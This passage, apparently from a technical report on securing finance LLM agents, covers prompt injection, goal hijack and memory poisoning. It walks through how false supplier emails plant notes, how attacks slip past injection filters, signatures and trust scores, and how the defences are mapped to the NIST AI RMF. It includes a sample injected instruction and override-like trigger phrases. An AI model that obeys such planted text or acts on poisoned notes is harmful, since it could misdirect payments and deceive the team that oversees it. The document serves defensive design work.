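The experiments assume that the person approves every legitimate action and stops every attack, but real reviewers are less reliable. Kolluri and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts start approving them without careful thought. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn about tired or overloaded reviewers, and Meta notes that a design that follows its rule can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. These sources don't show how often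 a finance team would miss a false payment.

Even an alert reviewer cannot notice something the approval screen leaves out, such as the false account number in the worked threat model. If the agent writes its own explanation of why a payment is necessary, the attacker may also influence what the screen shows. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker cannot alter. For the purchasing assistant, ordinary code should assemble the screen from the payment request and the company's records. It should highlight anything unusual, such as bank details that changed in the past month, and keep the supplier's own words separate.

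A team can measure how often its reviewers miss false requests by occasionally inserting one that cannot lead to a real payment. By the same calculation used for zero failures, reviewers who catch all of 20 inserted requests could still be missing up to 14% of such requests, at 95% confidence. If the miss rate is high, giving reviewers fewer requests will probably help more than reminding them again to be careful.

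### Attacks that leave the plan unchanged

Fixing the plan prevents an attacker from adding a step, but the existing steps can still process false data. Costa et al. describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. An instruction in one email cannot change who receives the summary, but it can make the summary empty. The policy could require the summary to contain only trusted data, but then the agent could not summarise outside emails.

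The two successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked. Garby and colleagues note that the same attack also succeeded against CaMeL in its original evaluation, where CaMeL's developers considered it outside their threat model. Labeling the file as untrusted does not show whether the payment in it is genuine.

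As with a false delivery claim, the remedy is to compare the value with a source the attacker does not control. The purchasing assistant has no such source for a supplier's explanation of a late delivery, so a false explanation can still end up in a draft reply. A designer should therefore record where each argument of every consequential tool gets its value. If a value comes from the email, the tool needs an independent source, a strict limit or a person's approval.

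### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

An agent cannot plan some tasks before it reads the data. If a user asks it to complete today's items on a to-do list, it cannot know which tools it needs until it has seen the list. Costa and colleagues found that such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. This helps explain why the protected agents do so poorly in banking.

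Restricted answers help when the designer can list the possible next steps. An isolated model could classify a supplier's email as an invoice, a delivery notice, a query or something else, and ordinary code could then start the fixed plan for that category. Emails in the last category would go to a person. An attacker can still choose which of the four plans runs, so each one has to be safe even when it runs at the wrong time.

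Hiding data from the planning model can also lead to poor decisions. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' untrusted subject lines, and the planning model classified a payment as suspicious from its size alone. It changed the password, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed. The security policy worked, but the agent took a consequential action without reading the most relevant evidence.

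A research or programming agent may have too many possible next steps to list, and each result can change what it should do next. None of the six patterns gives such an agent both full freedom and a guarantee against goal hijack. The designer can let it work freely in a sandbox that has nothing confidential in it and no connection to other systems, then have a person or a strict check decide which results leave. In the finance team's case, an agent could investigate a disputed invoice this way, using only copies of that supplier's documents. Any refund or payment would still need a separate request to the purchasing assistant.

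## Design controls for agent memory

A payment run with a fixed plan can still go wrong if it relies on a false note that the purchasing assistant saved three weeks earlier. Designers can reduce the chance that the assistant saves, retrieves or acts on such a note, and they can start before the assistant has a memory store.

### Whether the agent needs long-term memory

Each kind of information in an agent's memory should have a reason to be there, because any saved note could be false. Much of what the purchasing assistant might save is already stored somewhere more reliable. If it keeps its own copy of an order's price, the copy can go out of date, or an attacker can get a false price saved instead. Looking up the price in the order records each time avoids both problems.

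The finance team might decide as follows:

| Information | Decision | Sessions that can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank details | Never save; use the verified records | None | Not kept |
| Prices and quantities | Never save; use the order records | None | Not kept |
| How a team member likes replies worded | Save | That member's | One year |
| An open invoice dispute | Save | The whole team's, for that supplier | Until it closes, at most 90 days |
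| A delivery date promised by email | Save as the supplier's claim | The whole team's, for that supplier | Until the date passes |

Removing memory doesn't help if the agent can get the same text elsewhere, as some models in Leong's tests did by searching the document collection again. Removing the tool for reading notes back stopped the attack completely on eight of nine open-weight models, and the ninth model's result did not recur in a later run. But the attack still succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs on three models served through Amazon Bedrock.

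### Limiting what can become a note

A write check is a test that content must pass before the agent stores it. The most dependable checks are ordinary code, and a fixed format gives that code specific fields to check. Each note might consist of a supplier number, a type from a short list, a value such as a date or an amount, a source and an expiry date. No field accepts a sentence, so the agent cannot store an instruction from an email, such as "skip the delivery check for Harlow Paper", although it could still store a false date.

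The format also excludes useful remarks that nobody anticipated, such as a supplier's explanation of a dispute. The team could save a link to the original email, which people can open but the model does not load.

Some agents save procedures for reuse, and a procedure has to contain instructions. Dash and colleagues consider procedures a more damaging target than stored facts because they directly control what the agent does. The safest course is for a person to review each new or revised procedure before the agent can use it, as programmers review code changes.

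For other notes, the team can require a person's confirmation. As with payment approvals, ordinary code should build the confirmation screen and show the exact value and who supplied it. A "yes" in the conversation should not count, because some attacks use that word as the trigger for telling the agent to save something. Confirmation takes staff time, so it is best kept for notes that could affect money or access.

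Forcepoint, a security company, proposes giving every candidate note a risk score. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, phrases such as "from now on" and vendors or web domains the agent has not seen before raise the score. Payment and banking details carry extra weight whatever their source. If a new note contradicts an old one, the system holds it until the user confirms it. ITPro reports that the system can also reject or quarantine a risky note, or mark it as untrusted.

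Forcepoint describes the scoring as heuristic, or based on rules of thumb. It is a vendor's proposal, and TechRadar gives no test results for it. The contradiction check would catch a false delivery date if the store already held the right one, but it would miss a false claim about a new supplier if the store held nothing that contradicted it. The check would also delay every genuine change to stored information.

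### How well write checks catch attacks

Prompt-injection filters are an obvious candidate for checking writes to memory. Dash and colleagues tested four against memory attacks. Some attacks contained recognisable signs such as commands or repetition, while others looked like ordinary facts or records of past tasks.

| Filter | Recognisable attacks caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
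|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor did best but still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking attacks. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate from 38% to 48%, but also raised the share of harmless inputs it flagged to 5.3%. Adapting PromptArmor made it slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false company policy can read exactly like a true one.

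Sharma (2026) formalizes this argument in *SMSR*. If an attacker can write fluent text on any topic, any fixed filter that judges notes only by their content will pass at least one false note. This rules out a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often a particular filter will fail.

Torres and colleagues designed a write check specifically for memory, called AM-Sentry. A language model scores each candidate note, and ordinary code decides whether to store it. The middle of its three policies uses four scores between 0 and 1: future utility *u*, reliability *r*, type *t* and origin *o*. It stores a note only if

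0.6*u* + 0.4*r* > 0.4 and *t*(1 − *o*) < 0.6

The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact, and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in that email scores 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8 on the second test, so the policy rejects it. A false delivery date scores 0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0 if the model classes it as a fact. If the model also rates the date as essential, the first test gives at least 0.6, even with a reliability of zero, and the policy stores the date. The second test ignores where a fact came from, which is a serious gap when attackers can attack using false facts alone.

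The strictest policy uses seven criteria, including whether the content could cause harm and whether it contradicts other notes. A second model looks for signs that the attacker's text manipulated the first. With this policy, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash stored 15% of the attacks on average, compared with about 98% across all tested models without a defence. Agents running on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%.

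Torres and colleagues then added a screen that checks notes again at retrieval and drops content such as instructions from untrusted sources. With both controls, the complete attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the first three models and 20% on Llama.

The defence made the agent only slightly less useful. For one memory design, the score for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on some models. However, the test covered only a simulated week of office work, the attackers did not know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition. Other defences did badly against attacks adapted to them, so these rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

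Model-based checks can also be too strict or too lenient. Sunil and colleagues gave a hospital-records agent a defence that combined a model's judgement with pattern checks to produce a trust score from 0 to 1. They tested it on 101 poisoned queries. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate notes, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them malicious.

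All 82 stored notes had a perfect trust score of 1.0, so a second filter, which removed notes scoring below 0.5 at retrieval, would have removed none. The same model ran both the agent and the guard, and it gave well-worded attacks high trust scores. A trust score is more useful when it is based on who supplied the information, which the harness can record, than when it is based on a model's rating of how convincing the information is.

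### Separation, expiry and signatures

The purchasing assistant began with one memory store for all twelve members of the team. Separate stores would stop an attack like MINJA, in which one user plants a record that affects another, but team members would no longer benefit from each other's notes. For this reason, Sunil and colleagues consider shared memory necessary for their hospital agent. A compromise is to keep new notes private until a person approves them for sharing.

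Separating memory by user does little against an attacker who sends emails, because the same user's assistant may read an email, save a note based on it, and use the note in a later session. Separating memory by task helps more. If the harness loads a note based on supplier A's emails only in sessions about supplier A, that supplier cannot use it to influence dealings with anyone else. However, the assistant may then miss a pattern that involves several suppliers.

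An expiry date limits how long a bad note can do harm. In the worked threat model, a 14-day limit would have removed the false bank details before the payment run on day 22, although the fraudster could have sent the email again. The limit would also remove true notes that the team still needs.

Sunil and colleagues reduce a note's trust score as it ages. This helps against false notes planted long ago, but a recent false note would rank above an older true one. If notes have an expiry date and each summary starts a new expiry period, a note's content can remain in memory past that date. A summary should therefore expire as soon as any of its source notes would have.

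A digital signature, like the integrity checks that ATFAA recommends, shows only that nobody has altered a note since the agent saved it. In Sharma's system, a server signs each note with a secret key, and the agent ignores notes without a valid signature. For attacks that wrote directly to the database, this reduced the success rate from 93–100% to zero. It did not stop attacks that went through the agent, because the server signed the resulting notes like any others.

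Sharma recommends changing the key regularly, which invalidates all earlier notes. Version history keeps each note's earlier text and a record of every change, so the team can restore a correct value after an attack. With version history, the company also keeps confidential text for longer.

### When a summary combines two notes

Summaries are the hard case for provenance labels, which record where each note came from and how far the team may trust it. Suppose the purchasing assistant keeps notes in ordinary sentences, and two of them concern the supplier Harlow Paper:

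- A team member wrote: "Harlow Paper's payment term is 30 days from delivery."
- The assistant saved this from an email: "Harlow Paper no longer issues delivery notes."

The second claim is false. The assistant later tidies its memory and replaces both notes with one: "Harlow Paper's payment term is 30 days from delivery, and it no longer issues delivery notes." When an invoice arrives for goods that were never shipped, the missing delivery note no longer looks suspicious.

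Without labels, a reader can't tell that half of this summary came from an email. A signature would not help, because the assistant did write the summary. A reader who knows that the payment term is correct may well trust the rest.

With labels, the summary takes the trust level of its least trusted source, as data does in FIDES, so all of it becomes untrusted, including the correct payment term. If this happens repeatedly, untrusted labels spread through the store. Suppose that a proportion *u* of the notes is untrusted, and that the assistant replaces all its notes with summaries, each based on five notes chosen at random. The untrusted share becomes

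1 − (1 − *u*)⁵

If 10% of the notes start out untrusted, the share rises to 41% after one round of summaries, 93% after two and almost 100% after three. Real summaries tend to combine related notes, which would slow the spread. But once nearly every note is untrusted, the labels no longer help anyone choose between notes, and the team will be tempted to ignore the labels.

The simplest remedy is to summarise trusted and untrusted notes separately. The untrusted share then stays near 10%, but the store is larger, and the model has to reconcile the two summaries whenever it uses them. Another option is to label each fact instead of each note. The fixed format makes this easy, but labelling facts separately loses the connections between them, such as the reason a delivery date changed.

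A person can also endorse an untrusted claim after checking it, in this case by phoning Harlow Paper. The endorsement should cover only that claim, not the whole summary.

### How MemLineage tracks origins

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to slow the spread of untrusted labels by estimating how much each source influenced a new note. When the agent writes a note, the system records every note it had just retrieved as a possible parent. It gives each parent *p* of the new note *c* a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) from 0 to 1, and ignores parents whose weight does not exceed a threshold τ. The label of *c* is then

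label(*c*) = the highest label(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

Labels run from 0 for trusted data to 3 for outside data, so the highest label belongs to the least trusted parent. In the example, the email's claim clearly influenced the summary. If its weight is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, the summary becomes untrusted. If the same email was merely in the context while the assistant wrote a note about another supplier, its weight might be 0.05, and that note would stay trusted.

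The system can assign the weights in different ways. Giving every retrieved note a weight of 1 misses no influence from those notes, but untrusted labels then spread as fast as before. A second language model can estimate each note's influence, but this adds a model call to every write. If the team has access to the agent model's internals, the system can also measure the model's attention, which determines how much each piece of text contributes to the output.

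The untrusted label can be lost when notes derive from other notes over many steps. Ouyang and Hou considered a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30% less than the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, the label would last for four links and be dropped at the fifth. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of that length, but a lower threshold labels more notes untrusted.

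MemLineage treats a note as trusted if none of its parents exceeds the threshold, so an attacker who gets the judging model to give the email a low weight can remove the untrusted label. Ouyang and Hou reduce this risk by passing the notes to the judge as quoted data, with an instruction not to obey them. This still depends on the judge following that instruction. A team can reverse the default and treat such notes as untrusted, but this causes more false alarms. The reversed default is safer for the purchasing assistant because a wrongly distrusted note leads only to a lookup or a question.

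The first evaluation was a scripted test of three attacks, without a real language model. In the first attack, the attacker planted a note without a valid key. In the second, the attacker planted one through the agent's normal writing process, and in the third, the attacker left material for the agent to turn into a harmful note. Signatures alone stopped only the first attack, while MemLineage stopped all three.

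Ouyang and Hou also tested six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. They deliberately made the agent vulnerable to text in tool results. All six attacks then succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage. With the agent's ordinary settings and no defence, only one of the six had succeeded.

These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often an attacker would get past it. Six trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence, and the scripted attacks did not adapt to the defence.

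### Choosing which notes to retrieve

A store with provenance labels can use them to decide which notes reach the model. One simple method multiplies a note's similarity to the request by a trust value. For example, a false note with a similarity of 0.9 and a trust value of 0.3 would score 0.27. A team member's note with a similarity of 0.6 and a trust value of 1 would score 0.6 and rank higher.

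If the false note is the only one on the subject, though, the assistant will still retrieve it. The team could set a minimum trust value, but that could also exclude supplier emails, which are often the only source for a delivery date. For such information, it is better to retrieve the note and display its source.

Sharma's system, SMSR, handles notes with valid signatures differently. For each question, it finds the 20 most relevant notes and picks five at random, and the agent answers using only those five. The system does this five times, and a second model judges each answer to be correct, malicious or neither. The system then returns an answer with the most common verdict.

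If one of the 20 notes is malicious, each sample has a 5/20 = 25% chance of including it. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which every sample that includes the bad note produces a malicious answer. For the malicious verdict to win, this has to happen in at least three of the five samples. The probability is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is the certified bound. It rises quickly with the number of bad notes.

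| Bad notes among the 20 | Certified bound | Notes to retrieve for a bound of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 |

The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials with one bad note. In a separate test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote the bad note itself. SMSR reduced the success rate in that test from 65.3% to 5.3%.

Counting verdicts instead of identical answers can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. In a small test of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 93.3% when the system chose the most common wording, but in 13.3% when it counted verdicts on the same answers. The malicious answers repeated one claim in similar words, whereas the honest answers varied.

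SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one. The share of ordinary questions it answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%. Accuracy could fall more on questions about a fact that appears in only one note, because a sample is as likely to omit a lone true note as a lone false one.

The bound also depends on conditions that the signatures do not enforce. An attacker who can keep sending emails may plant many notes, so the team has to limit how many notes each source can create and reject near-copies. The judge must recognise a malicious answer from only the question and the answer. If the team has a reliable record that would settle the question, the assistant should use it directly. The calculation also assumes that a malicious answer needs three votes, but with three possible verdicts, two malicious votes can tie for first place, so a tie should count as no answer.

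Sharma tested questions about company policy, not actions. An agent that makes payments would have to hold back every tool call until after the vote, or it might pay the same invoice five times.

A simpler defence did at least as well in the same test. It compared the agent's answer with one produced without notes, and used the answer produced without notes if the two disagreed. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time. But this method has no certified bound, and it would presumably discard true notes about things the model could not otherwise know, which are the main reason to have a memory.

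### What a note may authorise

All of these controls can let a false note through, so the design also has to limit the effect a note can have. For the purchasing assistant, no stored note can by itself authorise a payment or a change of permissions. If the assistant reads in a note that a supplier has changed banks, it may ask the team to phone the supplier, but it cannot change the payee. A note also cannot exempt a supplier from order matching or raise a payment limit.

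Code has to enforce this rule. Leong put similar rules in the prompt, telling models to check where recalled facts came from and never to send email to addresses the user had not provided. The attack still succeeded in 77.8% of runs.

Ouyang and Hou enforce such a rule just before each sensitive tool call. A policy lists the sources that may supply each important argument. The recipient of a payment, for example, could come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but not from an outsider's to-do list, even if that list is in the context window. If an argument comes from an unauthorised source, the system can refuse the call, ask the user, substitute a value from a trusted source if there is one, or remove the untrusted note and have the model try again.

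This lets the assistant make some use of untrusted notes without letting them control payments. For example, it can mention a supplier's promised delivery date in a draft reply and show its source, but the payment tool does not use that date. However, someone has to write and maintain a policy for every sensitive tool argument, and any they forget may be unprotected.

A check on payments also cannot detect a note that prevents a payment. If a false note marks an invoice as disputed, the assistant may leave the supplier unpaid without making any suspicious tool call. A weekly list of overdue invoices, which ordinary code can produce from the company's records, would reveal the missed payment.

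### Removing a bad note and everything derived from it

When the team finds a bad note, it should first remove the email or document the note came from, so that the assistant doesn't save a new copy. The team can then use the records of parent notes to find every summary and note that drew on the bad one.

Suppose the false claim about Harlow Paper went into two summaries, which then contributed to five more notes. The team would have eight notes to remove or repair, counting the original. Without records of where each note came from, it would have to search for similar wording, which could miss a paraphrase, or restore the whole memory to a date before the attack. If the assistant had saved 200 notes after that date, including these eight, the team would lose 192 good ones.

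Tracing also depends on how accurately the system assigns parents. If it counts everything in the context window as a parent, the team may have to review dozens of notes that the false claim never influenced, but a threshold may miss a copy of the claim. A sensible approach is to suspend the notes on the broad list, then restore the harmless ones after a check.

Deleting a summary also removes its correct parts, such as Harlow Paper's payment term. The assistant can rebuild the summary if the team has kept the original notes, so they are worth archiving after each summary, out of the assistant's reach. This requires more storage and means the company holds suppliers' information for longer.

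Deleting a note should leave a record. MemLineage adds a signed log entry that names the removed note and gives the reason, and it keeps the note's original entry, so an attacker cannot erase the evidence unnoticed. The log stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each note instead of its text, so a team could erase confidential text and still prove that the note existed.

The false claim may also have spread beyond the assistant's memory. A team member may have copied it into a supplier's record or sent it in a reply, and the assistant may have paid an invoice because of it. To find these cases, the team needs a log of which notes each session loaded and which actions followed. If the designers did not include one, the team has to check every payment and reply since the email arrived.

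## Recording design decisions under the NIST Map function

The finance team has decided what the purchasing assistant may read, save and recall, and what payments it may make. Whoever takes over the assistant in two years will need to know what the team decided, why, and who accepted the remaining risks. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in 2023, offers a structure for recording this.

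NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the voluntary framework into four functions. Govern sets an organisation's policies, responsibilities and attitude to risk. Map establishes what a system is for, where it will run and what could go wrong. Measure tests and monitors those risks, and Manage covers the response to them. Govern applies across the other three, and most users would start with Map after setting their policies.

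NIST says the actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may apply all or some of them. Two companies can therefore both claim to follow the framework and have very different records. NIST is revising version 1.0, so a record should state which version of the framework it follows.

### The five categories of Map

Map has five categories, MAP 1 to MAP 5, with 18 subcategories in total. An organisation that completes Map should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision about whether to "design, develop, or deploy" the system. Taken literally, this puts Map before design, but a team can't list the controls on a payment tool that it hasn't designed yet, so it makes more sense to go through Map twice. A short first pass covers the purpose, the acceptable losses and the scope, and may show that the task doesn't need an agent. The second pass records the finished design before anyone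 builds it. This is consistent with the framework, since NIST calls the process iterative.

MAP 1 covers the system's context, including its intended purposes, its users and their expectations, the relevant laws, the settings where people will use it, and the assumptions behind all of these. It also covers the system's requirements and the organisation's risk tolerance, meaning how much harm or loss the organisation will accept. An assumption such as "only staff write to the order records" belongs here. If it is written down, a colleague can point out that staff paste suppliers' delivery remarks into those records.

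Under MAP 2, the team categorises the system by its tasks and methods. NIST gives classifiers, generative models and recommenders as examples. "Generative model" describes both the purchasing assistant and a chatbot that cannot make payments, so the team should add that the assistant acts through tools. The team also documents the limits of the system's knowledge, how people may use and oversee its output, and how the system will be tested.

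Under MAP 3, the team compares the expected benefits with the costs, including non-financial costs such as staff time. For example, a 500-pound payment limit would have required eleven extra approvals per working day. MAP 3 also covers the system's scope, operator training, and human oversight.

MAP 4 covers the system's components, including software and data from other companies. One subcategory deals with their technical and legal risks, such as intellectual property infringement, and the other with the organisation's controls on them.

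MAP 5 covers the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad, on people inside and outside the organisation. A security analysis can miss the impacts on outsiders. The worked threat model listed only the company's assets, but if a false note marks an invoice as disputed, a small supplier may go unpaid.

### From design decisions to documents

Eight Map subcategories cover most of the decisions that matter for goal hijack and memory poisoning. NIST doesn't prescribe the documents in this table, and some of the links go beyond NIST's wording.

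| Design decision | Subcategory | Document produced | Basis in NIST's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and forbidden goals | MAP 1.1 | Statement of purpose, with a list of goals the agent must never pursue | Purpose is explicit; forbidden goals are an interpretation |
| Risk tolerance | MAP 1.5 | Limits on acceptable losses | Explicit |
| Security requirements | MAP 1.6 | List of testable requirements | Interpretation: NIST asks for system requirements and gives only a privacy example |
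| Knowledge limits and oversight of outputs | MAP 2.2 | List of what the agent cannot know, and who checks its output | Explicit |
| Permitted scope | MAP 3.3 | List of allowed tasks, data sources and tool operations | Scope is explicit; tool operations are an interpretation |
| Human oversight | MAP 3.5 | Approval rules and a sample approval screen | Explicit |
| Controls on tools, memory stores and other components | MAP 4.2 | Register of components and their controls | Component controls are explicit; counting a memory store as a component is an interpretation |
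| Likelihood and size of impacts | MAP 5.1 | Table of estimates, with the evidence for each | Explicit; applying it to deliberate attacks is an interpretation |

MAP 2.2 and MAP 3.5 overlap. MAP 2.2 covers what people do with the output, such as a team member reading each draft reply before sending it. MAP 3.5 covers the process for supervising the system, such as who approves a large payment. Under MAP 3.5, the organisation is also meant to assess that process, so results from testing the reviewers with false payment requests would be suitable evidence.

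### The purchasing assistant's record

Four completed rows might look like this. All the figures are invented, and the estimates in the last row are for the current design.

| Subcategory | Entry | Owner | Reopened when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | Drafts replies to suppliers and pays invoices that match an open order. Must never choose or change a payee's account, create a supplier, or give one supplier's prices to another. | Finance team manager | The assistant gets new users or a new purpose |
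| MAP 1.5 | At most 2,000 pounds a year in expected losses from attacks, and at most 5,000 pounds in unattended payments on any one day. | Finance director | Either limit changes, or an incident exceeds one |
| MAP 4.2 | The payment tool takes a supplier number and looks up the account in the verified records. The order lookup returns only the current supplier's orders. Notes contain no bank details, expire on a set date and cannot authorise a payment. | Lead developer | A tool gains an operation, or the team changes what the assistant saves |
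| MAP 5.1 | Payment fraud: 50 attempts a year × 0.1% × 4,800 pounds = 240 pounds. Disclosure of a competitor's orders: 50 × 0.1% × 1,500 pounds = 75 pounds. | Finance team manager | A test or an incident contradicts an estimate |

The go/no-go decision compares the expected loss recorded under MAP 5.1 with the tolerance recorded under MAP 1.5. The first version of the design had an expected yearly loss of 3,000 + 4,800 = 7,800 pounds, well above the tolerance of 2,000, so the decision would have been no-go. The current design has an expected yearly loss of 315 pounds. The daily limit is also needed because a yearly average can hide a rare but very large loss.

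The 0.1% for payment fraud is a guess, so the team should work out how wrong it could be without changing the decision. If the disclosure estimate stays the same, the fraud figure could rise to about 0.8% before the total passes 2,000 pounds, which is a reasonable but not enormous margin.

### What Map leaves to the threat model

None of Map's 18 subcategories contains the word "security" or mentions an attack, so a team could conscientiously complete them all without considering who might attack the system. Yet MEASURE 2.7 calls for an evaluation of security and resilience "as identified in the map function", which relies on information that no Map subcategory explicitly covers. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also refers to Measure, not Map, for the framework's subcategories on security assessment.

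The closest thing to an attacker model in Map is the suggestion to anticipate risks from use beyond the intended use. That would cover an employee who gets the assistant to pay a personal bill, but not a fraudster who emails the supplier mailbox, because the fraudster isn't using the assistant.

A newer NIST draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and gives December 18, 2026 as the deadline for comments. A threat model should list the attacker's knowledge separately, because a defence can fail more often against someone who knows how it works, as Nasr and colleagues found.

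Map also has no test of whether a control is good enough. Suppose the register of components contained the entry "Notes: the prompt tells the model to check where recalled facts came from." This entry would satisfy MAP 4.2, which covers only identifying and documenting controls. Yet in Leong's tests, similar prompt rules usually failed to stop the attack.

The system boundary recorded under Map can change whenever the agent gets a new tool. For example, adding a web search to the purchasing assistant would change the scope in MAP 3.3 and the outside data in MAP 4.1, and would require a control under MAP 4.2 and an estimate of the search's possible harm under MAP 5.1. NIST tells users to keep applying Map as a system's context and capabilities change, but it doesn't list the events that should prompt a review. The team can use its own list of reasons to reopen the threat model to decide when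 to review the Map record as well.

Some of this is reasonable. The framework has to cover systems that score credit applications as well as agents that pay invoices, and a built-in list of attacks on agents would be irrelevant to many users and would soon be out of date.

The team can record the harmful impacts from the threat model's attack trees under MAP 5.1, its requirements under MAP 1.6, and the component controls that block attack paths under MAP 4.2. For the false bank details, a reviewer can trace the fraudster's email to the requirement that no email, note or order record may set a payee, and then to the payment tool that enforces it.

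The threat model should remain the main document, and the Map record should refer to it, because an attack tree loses its structure in a table cell. The team should also give each decision its own identifier and list NIST's subcategory number in a separate column, so that only that column has to change if the revised framework renumbers the subcategories.

### Where Measure and Manage take over

Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation should choose how to measure the risks identified under Map, starting with the most significant, and document any that it will not or cannot measure. For the purchasing assistant, payment fraud is one the team cannot measure. To show that the chance of fraud is below 0.8%, the team would need about 375 independent attempts without a success. Fraud now depends on deceiving the two people who approve changes to bank details, and nobody can send them 375 convincing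 false requests without disrupting their work. The team should therefore record the estimate as untested.

The release tests from the worked threat model belong under MEASURE 2.7. NIST also calls for assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. For the assistant, someone besides the developer of the payment tool should also try to break it. After release, MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the components identified under Map.

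MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to setting a pass mark, by requiring that the remaining risk not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. Its wording concerns safety, but the same comparison works for security. The comparison depends entirely on how the team recorded its tolerance under MAP 1.5, because testers can compare a result with "at most 2,000 pounds a year" but not with "a low appetite for risk".

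The results then go to Manage. NIST's options include recalibrating a system, reducing its impact and removing it from use, along with controls that detect a problem, compensate for it or help the organisation recover. Suppose a test shows that a note with bank details got past the write check. Until the check is fixed, the payment tool compensates by ignoring account numbers from notes. The team can restore the notes from their version history, fix the check and run the test again. If the fix keeps failing, the team can switch off long-term memory. Any of these steps changes the design, so the team has to update the Map record too.

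### NIST's own work on agents

Several NIST projects could eventually make it easier to write a Map record for an agent, but most of the material is still in draft.

CAISI issued the request for information in January 2026. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as paying an invoice, and excludes chatbots and document-search systems that do not act autonomously. NIST divides the new risks into three groups: attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm themselves, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. Its examples include indirect prompt injection but not the poisoning of an agent's notes. NIST also asks which methods could identify threats while developers are still building an agent, so it evidently did not regard that as settled.

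*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents face new security threats and that these discourage adoption. Respondents thought basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. People who answer such a request are likely to be worried about the subject already, so their agreement is weak evidence of how large the threat is. The responses are better evidence of what they want from the government, including practical guidance, information-sharing and standards.

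Two of the responses directly address design. *Agent Security RFI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that the field has no mature frameworks for trusting an agent's judgement as well as its execution. It predicts that without them, adoption will either stall or continue unchecked until a serious breach. The Computing Community Consortium says that much security work has historically come after design or deployment, and urges NIST to create incentives for companies to start earlier.

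The project most relevant to MAP 4.2 concerns control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay does this by selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and setting specific values. An overlay for agents could give a finance team named controls to put in its register, so the team would not have to invent its own. However, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposals. The concept paper dates from August 2025, and the only draft text is an outline for predictive AI, from January 2026.

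The unusual title comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". An "SI agent" in a recent NIST document is an AI agent. CAISI has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Older publications keep their original wording, so anyone searching for guidance needs to use both terms.

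The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies a different NIST framework, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft gives each of the framework's subcategories a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. The profile could help a security department fit the purchasing assistant into its existing programme, but it adds nothing to the Map subcategories. NIST planned a fuller public draft after comments closed on January 30, 2026.

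In February 2026, CAISI also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

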